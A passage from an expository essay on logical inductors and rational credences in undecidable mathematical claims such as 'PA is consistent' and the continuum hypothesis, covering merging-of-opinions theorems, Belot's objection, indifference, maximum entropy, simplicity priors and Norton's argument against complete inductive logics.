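The 10-cent price for distant digits of π comes from a theorem about pseudorandom sentences. A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a proportion p of the sentences selected by any efficient, continuous rule are theorems. The market's price on day n for the nth sentence then approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. If no such rule can find 7s more or less often than one time in ten, the price approaches 10 cents.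 Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process has reached the digit.

### Where the proofs need an answer

Each proof describes a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. All these traders depend on the theory to settle what they buy.

If the market priced the new sentence about the digits of π below 8 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy whenever the price fell below 9 cents, while never holding more than one share in total whose value was still in doubt. Once the deductive process settles a sentence, its share has the same value in every plausible world, and the trader can buy again. The trader's shares cost at most 9 cents each and pay 10 cents on average, so its gains grow without limit while at most one share is ever at risk.

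If the sentences were independent, the first share would stay in doubt forever and the trader could never buy a second within its limit.

The trader in the feedback proof bets a fixed fraction of its wealth each time and sells the shares on the next chosen day. Suppose half the sentences are true but the market prices them all at 40 cents. The trader starts with $1 and each time buys a tenth of a share for every dollar it has. Its wealth grows by 6% when the sentence is true and shrinks by 4% when the sentence is false. One true sentence and one false one together multiply its wealth by 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176, so after 1,000 of each it has about $38 million.

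This works only if the resale price is close to the truth. By the next chosen day, a fast program can have worked out the answer, so the market's price must be near $1 or $0. The program can't work out an answer for an independent sentence, so the trader may buy at 40 cents and find the price still at 40 cents on every later day.

The proof of recurring unbiasedness uses batches of small purchases. It requires each batch to be worth the same amount in every world consistent with the theory, so that a batch that makes a profit in one world makes it in all of them. But independent sentences are worth $1 in some of those worlds and nothing in others.

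These theorems are false for independent sentences. Suppose a list repeats one independent sentence φ every day, and the market's price for φ converges to 90 cents. The theory doesn't prove φ, so if tᵢ is 0 for every unproved sentence, the bias converges to 90 cents. By the same rule, the bias for a list that repeats "not φ" converges to 10 cents. Both biases could vanish only if both prices went to 0, but the two prices must approach a total of $1. Setting tᵢ by whether the sentence is true doesn't fix the problem either. If φ is the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" and its price converges to 99 cents, the bias also converges to 99 cents, and no efficient trader can exploit it.

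### Equal records, opposite beliefs

Two logical inductors for the same theory can be built to price φ differently in the limit, one at 90 cents and the other at 10.

| | 90-cent market | 10-cent market |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting price of any theorem | $1 | $1 |
| Limiting price of any refutable sentence | $0 | $0 |
| Day-n price of "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", for large n | about 10 cents | about 10 cents |
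| Limiting price of φ | 90 cents | 10 cents |

The markets agree in the limit on every question the theory can settle, so even a complete record of settled questions would give no reason to prefer one market over the other.

A finite record on answered questions might favor one market. For example, the market that ends at 90 cents might have predicted theorems better over the first million days. But swapping the two markets' prices for those days would leave both unexploitable and their limits unchanged, and the market that ends at 10 cents would then have the better record.

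One market could also have a lasting speed advantage, for instance because it resists exploitation by traders with exponential computing time. That is a good reason to prefer its prices on hard decidable questions, but not to adopt its price for φ, because markets that resist those traders can also end at either 90 or 10 cents.

The theory proves the same theorems whether φ is true or false. Conditioning the 90-cent market on φ gives a logical inductor for the theory plus φ, and conditioning it on "not φ" gives one for the theory plus "not φ". If neither can predict distant digits of π better than chance, both price a 7 at about 10 cents, so finding out the digit doesn't favour φ or its negation. The original market therefore prices "φ, and the digit is a 7" at about 9 cents, which is 90% of 10.

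A good record on checked questions often carries over to unchecked ones. If a fire destroys a random tenth of a hospital's test results, a doctor who was right in 80% of the surviving cases was probably right in about 80% of the lost ones too. This inference works because the fire had nothing to do with who was ill. Independent sentences aren't a random sample like the lost results, because they go unanswered precisely when the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The claim about Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver has a similar problem. Historians can build up a record on dates and documents, but no claim about what would have happened in 1914 has ever been settled. Anyone who extends the record to such claims has to assume that the same skill applies.

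### How proofs affect open questions

Settled questions affect unsettled ones when the theory proves a logical relation between them. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, so is PA. Suppose a market prices "ZFC is consistent" at 60 cents and "PA is consistent" at 30 cents before this theorem appears. The table divides those prices among the four combinations of truth values and shows the effect of conditioning on the theorem.

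| "ZFC is consistent" | "PA is consistent" | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 25 cents | 38 cents |
| true | false | 35 cents | 0 |
| false | true | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| false | false | 35 cents | 54 cents |

The theorem rules out the second row, and the other three prices increase in proportion until they add up to $1. "ZFC is consistent" falls from 60 cents to 38, and "PA is consistent" rises from 30 to 46.

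The theorem requires only that "PA is consistent" cost at least as much as "ZFC is consistent", so prices of 95 cents for the first and 5 cents for the second would also do. A logical inductor's prices satisfy such relations even before the deductive process reaches them, provided an efficient procedure can list them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an endless list of groups of seven sentences, exactly three of which are true in each group. In time, the market's prices for each new group add up to about $3, even if they don't show which three are true.

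A proof can also support an open claim without settling it. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Because the conjecture implies Zhang's theorem, someone who had given the conjecture a probability of 60% and the theorem 80% should, by the laws of probability, have raised the conjecture to 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 75%.

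For an independent sentence, such a rise need not last. Suppose φ costs 10 cents and implies a conjecture that costs 20. Conditioning on a proof of the conjecture would raise the price of φ to 50 cents. But in the market built to hold φ at 10 cents, Vice would then sell shares of φ until the price came back down. The proof permanently affects only the prices of combinations of truth values that it rules out, and it rules out neither φ nor its negation.

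### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians recently got an answer to a question on which many of them had a firm opinion. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product contains n² numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of later work lowered it to about 2.37.

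Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the computer scientist Chris Umans said he wanted it to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admitted that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart on this question. Strassen disagreed, and answered "no" five times when his colleague Virginia Vassilevska Williams asked him whether 2 was possible.

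In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a proof, written by an internal AI model, that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for n × n matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion multiplications in the textbook method.

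The proof relates matrix multiplication to checking whether lists contain repeated items. If the exponent were below 9/4, the circuits that check many separate lists could be made smaller than a known lower limit allows. The proof checker Lean has verified the bound for circuits that don't use division. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, which the new bound rules out.

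Someone who bought a share in "the exponent is 2" for 80 cents in 2021 has now lost 80 cents. Until the lower bound appeared, nothing in the record revealed the error, because each improvement, from 2.81 down to 2.37, was equally consistent with an exponent of 2 and an exponent of 2.25. The optimists could have held coherent beliefs and made excellent predictions about other algorithms. If the question had been independent of the axioms, they could have gone on believing the exponent was 2 forever without losing a bet.

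### When opinions merge

Two people can also come to agree gradually, without a single decisive answer. Suppose Anna and Ben know that a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that it is biased and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance, so she gives heads on the first toss a probability of 77% and he gives it 53%. After 20 tosses with 16 heads, she is 99.8% sure that the coin is biased and he is 84% sure. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 80% and 75%, and more tosses will bring them closer.

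David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, it concerns two people who start with different probabilities and watch the same endless stream of data. If Ben gives probability 0 to every event to which Anna gives probability 0, he must be certain that their predictions will merge. If Anna also gives probability 0 to every event to which Ben does, she must be certain of it too. The predictions merge in total variation, which means that Anna and Ben eventually give nearly the same probability to every event in the stream's future.

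Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, express the condition as agreement about which events are possible. If Ben were certain the coin was fair, he would give probability 0 to a long-run frequency of 80% heads, while Anna would give it a positive probability. No run of heads would change Ben's mind.

The theorem covers only what the stream will eventually show. Suppose Anna and Ben also disagree about whether Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Anna's odds in favour are 9 to 1, and Ben's are 1 to 9. Then someone finds a letter that both consider three times as likely to exist if she sneezed as if she didn't. This triples both people's odds, to 27 to 1 for Anna and 1 to 3 for Ben, which gives credences of 96% and 25%.

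Her odds are 81 times his both before and after the letter. This ratio stays the same as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if Cleopatra sneezed and if she didn't. If supporting evidence kept arriving forever, both sets of odds could grow without limit, and both people would approach certainty. If the evidence runs out, they will still disagree about the sneeze, though they may make identical predictions about every document archaeologists will ever find. The theorem guarantees only that agreement about predictions.

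*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves that unless two forecasters' predictions converge in total variation, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against his forecasts. Yet the 90-cent and 10-cent markets disagree forever about φ, and neither is exploitable. The two results are compatible because the forecasters predict outcomes that are later observed, while the truth value of φ is never revealed.

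In 1982, Gaifman and Snir extended the merging result to sentences that combine arithmetic with observations, such as the colours of swans. If two reasoners give probability 0 to the same sentences, and the evidence eventually distinguishes any two models they consider possible, then each reasoner is certain that their credences in all sentences will merge, and that the credence in each sentence will converge to its truth value.

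This seems to include "PA is consistent", but the reasoners agree on that sentence from the start. Mercier and colleagues explain that all the models in this framework contain the ordinary numbers, and that every reasoner gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 before seeing any evidence. If the reasoners also considered non-standard models, the theorem's other requirement would fail, because observations of swans and proofs from PA can't distinguish a model in which PA is consistent from one in which it isn't.

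### Whether universal inductors must merge

Universal inductors predict strings of bits, so we can ask whether any two of them meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. They do if each dominates the other, meaning that their limiting probabilities always stay within some fixed factor of each other. That question was open in 2016 and appears to still be open.

No single factor works for every pair of inductors. A builder can use Vice to set the limiting probability that the first bit is 1 to 0.999 in one inductor and 0.001 in another. The factor for that pair must be at least 999, and more extreme probabilities can make it arbitrarily large. Each pair could still have its own factor.

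Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to all these inductors. The bound uses a universal semimeasure, an idealised, uncomputable predictor that favours strings produced by short programs. An inductor's limiting probability for any initial string is at least some fixed fraction of the semimeasure's. But the inductor's probability can exceed the semimeasure's by any factor on some strings, so two inductors could both satisfy the bound and still diverge from each other.

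If any two universal inductors did dominate each other, their limiting probabilities would come to agree about later bits as both were conditioned on more of the same endless string. They could still disagree about φ, since domination allows prices to differ by a constant factor, and 90 cents is only nine times 10 cents.

### Belot's objection to convergence theorems

Some related theorems establish convergence to the truth as well as agreement. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) summarises one that Joseph Doob proved in 1953. For any hypothesis that the complete stream of data would settle, a Bayesian's credence converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of streams to which she herself gives probability 0.

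Many Bayesians regard this as reassuring. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers it a liability, because it obliges Bayesians to be certain that they will succeed. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

Suppose Anna watches an endless string of bits and wonders whether the 1s will eventually stop. She is open-minded, so no finite beginning makes her certain either way. An opponent who controls the bits can add 0s until her credence that the 1s will stop passes 90%, then add bits that bring it below 10%, and repeat this forever. The 1s never stop, yet her credence keeps rising above 90%. The opponent can do this after any finite beginning.

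In the topological sense, this makes such failures typical and her successes negligible. Yet Doob's theorem implies that she must give the failures probability 0. *Pride and Probability* describes her as barred from acknowledging that failure is the typical outcome.

One reply gives up countable additivity, the law that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. *Bayesian Humility*, by the philosopher Adam Elga, points out that Bayesians who reject this law may doubt that they will converge to the truth. The limiting prices of the 1-cent market already break a similar rule, since they give each possible length of a proof of 0 = 1 no chance but put the existence of a proof at 99 cents. *Deceptive Credences* objects that Elga's proposal permits deceptive credences, and that these are not modest at all.

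Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, instead reject Belot's standard. They argue that the topological conditions behind his criticism are self-defeating because they require extreme credences about matters such as long-run frequencies. In the topological sense, a typical infinite sequence of coin tosses has no long-run proportion of heads, because the proportion never settles. Someone who based her expectations on topology would have to be certain of this before the first toss, and that certainty would be immodest.

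That seems a strong reply to the use of topology, though it doesn't explain why Anna should be certain of her own success. Cisewski and colleagues propose a different test of modesty, based on Blackwell and Dubins's result, under which people with rival scientific opinions should let new facts resolve their disputes. Two people who price φ at 90 and 10 cents can be willing to let new facts decide between them, but no theorem will ever settle their dispute.

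## Principles that would narrow the range, and whether one value is right

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed principles, beyond coherence and inexploitability, for choosing a credence in a claim that no theorem will settle, such as the continuum hypothesis. Most of these principles produce a number, but it depends on choices that seem unrelated to sets, such as the wording of the question.

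### Symmetry and indifference

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all the same credence. If the possibilities are that the continuum hypothesis is true and that it is false, each gets 1/2.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic of induction on symmetries of this kind. He considered an endless supply of named objects and a property that each object either has or lacks. It should make no difference which object has which name, and an unexamined object should be as likely to have the property as to lack it. Carnap arrived at a family of rules, which Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, sets out. If m of the first k objects have the property, the credence that the next one has it is

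(m + λ/2) / (k + λ),

where λ can be any number from 0 upwards, or infinite. Before any observations, the credence is 1/2 for every λ above 0. If eight of the first ten objects have the property, the credence for the eleventh is 0.8 when λ is 0, 0.75 when λ is 2 and 0.65 when λ is 10. When λ is infinite, it stays at 0.5 whatever anyone observes. Williamson complains that Carnap gave little guidance on which λ to choose.

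For every λ above 0, these rules give the claim that every object has the property a starting credence of 0, and no number of favourable observations can raise it. When λ is 2, for example, the credence that the first n objects all have the property is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which comes to 1/(n + 1) and approaches 0 as n grows.

In pure inductive logic, which continues Carnap's work, logicians imagine someone who knows nothing about the world and study which symmetry principles her credences can satisfy together. Swapping a property with its absence is harmless for her, because no axioms connect the property to anything else. The same swap causes problems in set theory. ZFC proves that some set has no members, and exchanging "is a member of" with "is not a member of" turns this into the claim that some set contains everything, which ZFC refutes.

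Credences in the sentences that PA leaves open cannot all be equal. Suppose every independent sentence had the same credence p. If φ is independent, so is "not φ", and their credences must add up to 1, so p is 1/2. But PA with φ as an extra axiom is also incomplete, so it leaves some sentence ψ undecided. Then "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" are both independent of PA, and each must have credence 1/2. Their credences add up to the credence in φ, which would then be 1 rather than 1/2.

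Anyone who uses the principle of indifference has to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Set theorists call the size of the whole numbers ℵ₀ and the next larger sizes ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the real numbers have size ℵ₁. If ZFC is consistent, it also allows them to have size ℵ₂, ℵ₃ or any later size in this sequence. The last row of the table uses the axiom of constructibility, which says that every set belongs to a sparse universe that Gödel described. This axiom implies the continuum hypothesis.

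| Possibilities treated as equal | Credence in the continuum hypothesis |
|---|---|
| the hypothesis is true; it is false | 1/2 |
| the real numbers have size ℵ₁; ℵ₂; something larger | 1/3 |
| they have size ℵ₁; ℵ₂; …; ℵ₉; something larger | 1/10 |
| the axiom of constructibility is true; it is false but the hypothesis is true; the hypothesis is false | 2/3 |

Each list covers every case without overlap, and ZFC permits every entry.

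### Maximum entropy

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule that also works when someone has partial evidence. The rule is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. Entropy is −ΣP log P, summed over all the basic possibilities, and it is largest when the probabilities are equal. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and we know only that the first has probability 0.1, the rule assigns 0.3 to each of the other three.

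Williamson justifies the rule by the losses that beliefs can cause. He argues that someone who does not yet know which decisions she will face should expect a loss proportional to −log P, where P is the credence she gave to whatever turns out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, a credence of 0.9 in the continuum hypothesis gives a loss of 0.15 units if the hypothesis is true and 3.3 if it is false. A credence of 0.5 gives a loss of one unit either way, and any other credence risks a larger loss. The forum post *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* applies similar reasoning to incomplete theories, by choosing the probabilities that score best against an adversary who picks the model.

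This is a good reason to spread credence evenly over a given list of possibilities, but it doesn't help anyone choose the list. With the three possibilities in the second row of the table, the worst case is smallest when each has credence 1/3.

Halpern and Koller give an example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If someone's language has only the word "colourful", maximum entropy gives probability 1/2 to an unknown object being colourful. If she instead has separate words for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, seven of the eight possible combinations make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8. The answer can still depend on her vocabulary when she has evidence, such as learning that half of all birds fly. The probability that an unknown animal is a bird is then 1/2 if her words are "bird" and "flies", but 2/3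 if they are "bird" and "flying bird".

Halpern and Koller prove that a rule that gives the same answer in every language yields essentially nothing beyond what follows by deduction when it starts from plain facts, without probabilities. For the continuum hypothesis, it would show only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1.

Maximum entropy also has a problem with general statements. Williamson extends the rule to a language with "every", "some" and infinitely many named objects. Under this rule, someone who is 70% sure that every object has a certain property should be 85% sure that the first object has it, because the remaining 30% is split equally between the first object having the property and lacking it. But without evidence, any sentence that names no particular object gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The continuum hypothesis is such a sentence, because we can state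 it using only "is a member of" and logical words.

The axioms of ZFC are also sentences of this kind, and the rule initially gives at least one of them probability 0. Before any evidence, it treats each sentence "a is a member of b" as the toss of a fair coin. A particular set is empty only if infinitely many tosses all come out the same way, which has probability 0. Adding up over all the named sets still gives 0, so the rule assigns probability 0 to the existence of an empty set, which ZFC proves. We therefore can't reach a credence in the continuum hypothesis by conditioning on ZFC, because ordinary conditioning requires a positive probability.

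We could still look for the distribution with the highest entropy among those that make the axioms certain, but there may not be one. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, discuss cases in which, for every candidate distribution, another has greater entropy. Williamson's convention in such cases is to consider all the distributions that fit the evidence. If set theory is such a case, the credence in the continuum hypothesis can again be anything from 0 to 1.

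Hutter and colleagues use relative entropy to measure how far a distribution has moved from a starting one, and their rule selects the smallest move that fits the evidence. If the evidence doesn't constrain a sentence, directly or through other sentences, its credence stays where it started, so someone still has to choose the starting distribution.

### Simplicity

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski proposed a starting distribution that favours simple theories. A random process builds a theory one sentence at a time. It assembles each sentence from randomly chosen symbols, which makes short sentences likelier than long ones, and adds the sentence to the theory unless it contradicts those already accepted. Sooner or later the theory includes either φ or "not φ", and the credence in φ is the chance that it includes φ. A computer can approximate this chance by running the process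 many times and searching longer and longer for contradictions.

To get a credence in the continuum hypothesis, we can start the process with the axioms of ZFC already in place. The exact value depends on every sentence that might settle the question, but a simplified calculation shows how the choice of language affects it. Suppose only the hypothesis and its negation could settle the question, and each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of selection. If the language has a short expression for "some set has an intermediate size", the hypothesis is the negation of that expression and needs one more symbol, so the odds are 2 to 1 against it and the credence is 1/3. If the language instead has an equally short expression for the hypothesis itself, the credence is 2/3.

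*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that samples computer programs. This version needs a reference machine, which determines what program each string of random bits stands for. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program that adds the continuum hypothesis to the theory has 3 bits, and the shortest that adds its negation has 8. If only these two programs mattered, the odds would be 32 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis, a credence of 97%. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, the credence would be 3%.

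When people use such methods to predict data, the choice of machine matters less as the data accumulate. A program of fixed length can translate between any two universal machines, so the choice changes the initial odds by only a limited factor, which enough evidence outweighs. For the continuum hypothesis, the theorems of ZFC never provide enough evidence to do this, so the odds continue to depend on the choice of machine.

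Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* reports on a 2013 MIRI workshop that looked for better starting distributions. One requirement was that a sentence of length l should have a credence of at least 2⁻ˡ unless logic rules it out. Demski's proposal meets this requirement. The minimum for a 30-symbol sentence is only about one in a billion, so the requirement, like the Occam bounds for logical inductors, excludes only extreme values.

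The workshop also found a case in which Demski's proposal goes wrong. Suppose no axiom says which numbers have a certain property, and someone learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have it. We would expect her to be 90% sure that any particular number has it. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each number that comes up, until it has marked 10% of the numbers as lacking the property. This takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ tosses, after which all the remaining numbers must have the property. Numbers with short descriptions tend to come up early, so its credence for them stays near 50%.

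Demski points out another weakness, which is that someone's credence in a general law need not approach 1 even as she finds more and more examples of it.

### Norton's argument

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks these failures have a common cause. In *No Place to Stand* (2021), he argues that no formal system can determine how strongly evidence supports a claim without factual input from outside. He calls a system complete if it needs no such input. A complete system can use only the deductive relations among sentences, meaning which sentences imply or contradict others.

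Suppose the police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. Each possibility excludes the other two and implies that the thief is in one of the three cities, so we could swap their names without changing any deductive relation. A complete system must therefore support all three equally. More generally, the support it gives a claim can depend only on how many basic possibilities the claim covers.

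The police can refine their description by listing ten hiding places in each city, which makes the probability that the thief is in Boston 10/30, or one third. Suppose the thief has an accomplice at police headquarters who divides the Boston locations into 1,000. The probability of Boston rises to 1,000/1,020, or 98%. If he divides the New York locations instead, it falls to 1%. The deductive relations don't distinguish a useful subdivision from a pointless one, such as Norton's example in *What Logics of Induction are There?* of dividing a candidate's election victory by the number of bats nesting in a belfry.

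Norton also requires that the support a system gives each claim settle down as descriptions become finer. But someone can always subdivide the descriptions again in a way that changes that support. The only complete systems that meet the requirement are trivial ones, which in the limit give every claim the same support. *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* proves this even for systems that don't follow the laws of probability.

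The police could stop subdividing, or declare one list of hiding places the right one. Norton replies that they would then be relying on outside knowledge about where thieves hide. Demski's proposal avoids the theorem in a similar way, by using sentence length as an extra input. Two sentences that imply each other have the same deductive relations but can have different lengths, and someone has to choose the grammar that determines those lengths. The order of the traders in a logical inductor is a similar input.

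Williamson's reply is the most promising. He accepts that the answer depends on language but denies that this makes it arbitrary. People develop languages to describe the world efficiently, so a language contains implicit evidence about the world. Someone who has separate words for red, blue and green probably has them because those differences matter. On this view, the principle of maximum entropy can legitimately give her a different answer from the one it gives someone who has only the word "colourful".

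Halpern and Koller find this partly convincing. They describe two people who have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. If their sensors determined their languages, they could reach different conclusions about the distance to the same tree, and would have to swap conclusions if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller suggest requiring the same answer only across reasonable changes of wording, such as replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow".

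Norton's main point still holds under both replies, because recognising an informative language or a reasonable change of wording takes outside knowledge. The replies still help with ordinary questions, where we have such knowledge, but they help much less with the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians list the possible sizes as ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on because that notation is convenient, which hardly seems to be evidence that a size of ℵ₁ is unlikely.

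Norton holds that local facts justify inductive inferences, and that different subjects need different methods. He concedes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that this leads to something like a regress, because we know those facts through further inductive inferences. In set theory it is hard even to find a suitable fact to start from.

### Consequences of new axioms

In a 1947 essay on the continuum problem, Gödel argued that mathematicians might accept a new axiom because of its consequences, much as physicists accept a hypothesis because of its predictions. Such an axiom might settle the continuum hypothesis.

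The philosopher David Corfield gives an example of this kind of reasoning in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone is only half sure of her formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. She should become more confident when a friend points out that the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero. Zhang's theorem supports the twin prime conjecture in the same way.

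For the continuum hypothesis, the inputs are credences in the rival axioms. The axiom of constructibility implies that the hypothesis is true. Martin's Maximum implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers, which makes the hypothesis false. Suppose Anna gives constructibility a credence of 10% and Martin's Maximum 60%. If she divides the remaining 30% equally between the hypothesis and its negation, her credence in the hypothesis is 25%, and 15 points of that come from the principle of indifference.

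The consequences that Anna would need to check are hard to check. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't make it possible to prove any new sentence of arithmetic. Cohen's method of forcing extends any universe of sets to one in which the hypothesis is true and to another in which it is false, without changing the whole numbers. A sentence of arithmetic that followed from the hypothesis or its negation would therefore already be true in every universe that satisfies ZFC, so no calculation with whole numbers can count for or against the hypothesis.

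The consequences that distinguish the two sides concern other infinite sets, and mathematicians disagree about which are believable. Gödel thought that the continuum hypothesis had several implausible consequences and expected it to turn out false, but others have found the same consequences unsurprising. Many set theorists reject the axiom of constructibility because it rules out certain very large infinite sets that they find useful. This is a recognisably mathematical reason, which makes judging by consequences more attractive than counting symbols. But it counts against only one axiom that implies the hypothesis, and the hypothesis can be true without that axiom.

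Arguments from consequences have more force for "ZFC is consistent". Axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist prove new sentences of arithmetic, including this one. If such an axiom led to a false claim about a particular calculation, someone could in principle discover the error. But these axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis.

### Whether one value is right

The search for a better principle assumes that some credences in an unsettled claim are better than others. De Finetti accepted any coherent set of prices, but only for claims that someone could settle. Someone who extends his view to the continuum hypothesis can say only that a credence of 0.9 describes how a person would trade if there were a market on the hypothesis. A person with a credence of 0.1 would trade differently, and neither would be mistaken.

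Norton objects that such numbers do not measure support. At first they are pure opinion, and after some evidence has come in they are a mixture of opinion and support that nobody can separate. One way to avoid arbitrary opinions is to consider every coherent distribution and accept only what is true of all of them. Williamson replies that this often allows a conclusion to have any probability from 0 to 1, as it does for the continuum hypothesis.

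Defenders of uniqueness hold that a given body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each claim, so two people with the same evidence and different credences can't both be fully rational. Permissivists think they sometimes can both be. Under uniqueness, a credence is a judgement of how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

The philosopher Roger White defends uniqueness with an argument that we can adapt to credences. Suppose Anna knows that the evidence makes credences of 0.1 and 0.9 equally rational. She could then ignore the evidence, take a pill that gave her one of the two at random, and be no less rational. A permissivist can answer that Anna's own standards, such as how much weight she gives simplicity, may favour one credence that the pill would often miss. This answer works less well for the continuum hypothesis, on which her standards may not favour any particular value.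 A builder who chooses Vice's target by tossing a coin is in much the same position as someone who takes the pill.

Uniqueness is more plausible for "PA is consistent". Mathematicians have worked with PA for over a century without finding a contradiction, and ZFC proves that there is none. Someone with a credence of 1% would be ignoring this evidence, even if no trader could exploit them. Many permissivists would also reject that credence, since they need not accept every coherent one.

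If people or machines can achieve rationality, the one rational credence can't be 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, because no computable reasoner could meet that standard even for arithmetic. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2023) considers an account of rationality unsatisfactory if it requires finite agents to do something they can't do, such as deciding which programs halt. He notes that the philosopher John Earman disagrees.

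Realists about sets, including Gödel, believe that the continuum hypothesis is true or false whether or not anyone can find out which. For them, a credence estimates the truth value, and one can measure its error, for example by squaring its distance from the truth. If the hypothesis is false, a credence of 0.9 has an error of 0.81 and a credence of 0.1 has an error of 0.01. Yuan describes coherent credences about arithmetic as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers, and a realist can think of credences about sets in the same way. A realist can also call a credence reasonable but far from the truth, like being 90% sure of rain on a day that stays dry.

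In a 2012 paper, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins argues for a multiverse of many equally real universes of sets, with the continuum hypothesis true in some and false in others. Set theorists understand in detail how to move between the two kinds by forcing, and Hamkins regards this knowledge as the answer to the question of whether the hypothesis is true. He doubts that a new axiom could settle the question, because set theorists know both kinds of universe so well that they would see any axiom that excluded one kind as an unjustified restriction.

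If Hamkins is right, 0.9 can't be an estimate of the hypothesis's truth value. It might be the proportion of universes in which the hypothesis is true, but nobody has a natural way to measure that. It might instead be a prediction that mathematicians will one day adopt an axiom that implies the hypothesis, which is a claim about their behaviour that events could confirm or refute. A pluralist can still have a credence that the hypothesis is true in a particular universe, but she has to say which one.

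### Errors that never cost a bettor money

Suppose the realist is right and a credence of 0.9 is far from the truth. We might still ask why that matters if the error can never cost its holder money. The betting arguments for coherence seem to raise this question, because their objection to a belief is that it causes losses.

But a choice can depend on a credence even if nobody ever settles a bet on it. Imagine a hospital that uses a drug to keep patients still during surgery and stop them forming memories. Nobody knows whether the patients feel pain during the operation, and no later discovery will reveal it. A second drug, which costs $50 per patient, would certainly prevent any pain. The hospital would pay up to $1,000 to spare one patient the pain of an operation. It should buy the second drug if its credence that patients feel pain is above 5%, since 5% of $1,000 is $50.

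Suppose one hospital has a credence of 1% that its patients feel pain, another has a credence of 20%, and each treats 10,000 patients. The first doesn't buy the drug and the second does. If the patients feel pain, the first hospital has put 10,000 people through painful operations. If they don't, the second has wasted $500,000. One of the hospitals has made a serious mistake, even though neither ever loses a bet on whether the patients feel pain.

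In this example, the first hospital's error harms the patients, even if the bettor loses nothing. Someone might reply that pain which nobody remembers or can detect is not a fact, so neither hospital's credence is inaccurate. Anyone who says this has abandoned the original objection, which was that an error doesn't matter if the bettor loses nothing by it.

Williamson's defence of maximum entropy also starts from the idea that beliefs guide actions and actions can lead to losses. Those losses depend on what is true and can occur whether or not anyone finds out. The hospital can't avoid the issue by declining to have a credence, because it must either buy the drug or not.

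The hospital needs only a reason to put its credence above or below 5%, not an exact value. The principle of indifference gives pain a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are pain and no pain, and 2/3 if they are no pain, mild pain and severe pain. To get below 5%, someone would have to list at least 20 kinds of painless state for each kind of painful one. An imprecise principle can be good enough for a decision like this, especially if evidence about the brain helps rule out strange lists.

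The objection is much stronger in mathematics. Suppose a decision depends on whether a program that searches for a contradiction in PA will halt. Anything that happens by a given date depends only on the bounded claim that the program has halted by then. A logical inductor's price for any such claim converges to the right value, even if its price for "PA is consistent" stays at 1 cent. The wrong price could mislead only someone who cared about the whole infinite future, or who used the unbounded claim where a bounded one would do. The continuum hypothesis has even less effect on practical decisions, since it makes no difference to any calculation with whole numbers. A realist may still want to believe the truth about sets for its own sake, but she can't point to anyone a false belief would harm the way the first hospital's belief may harm its patients.

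## Markets that pay on other people's reports

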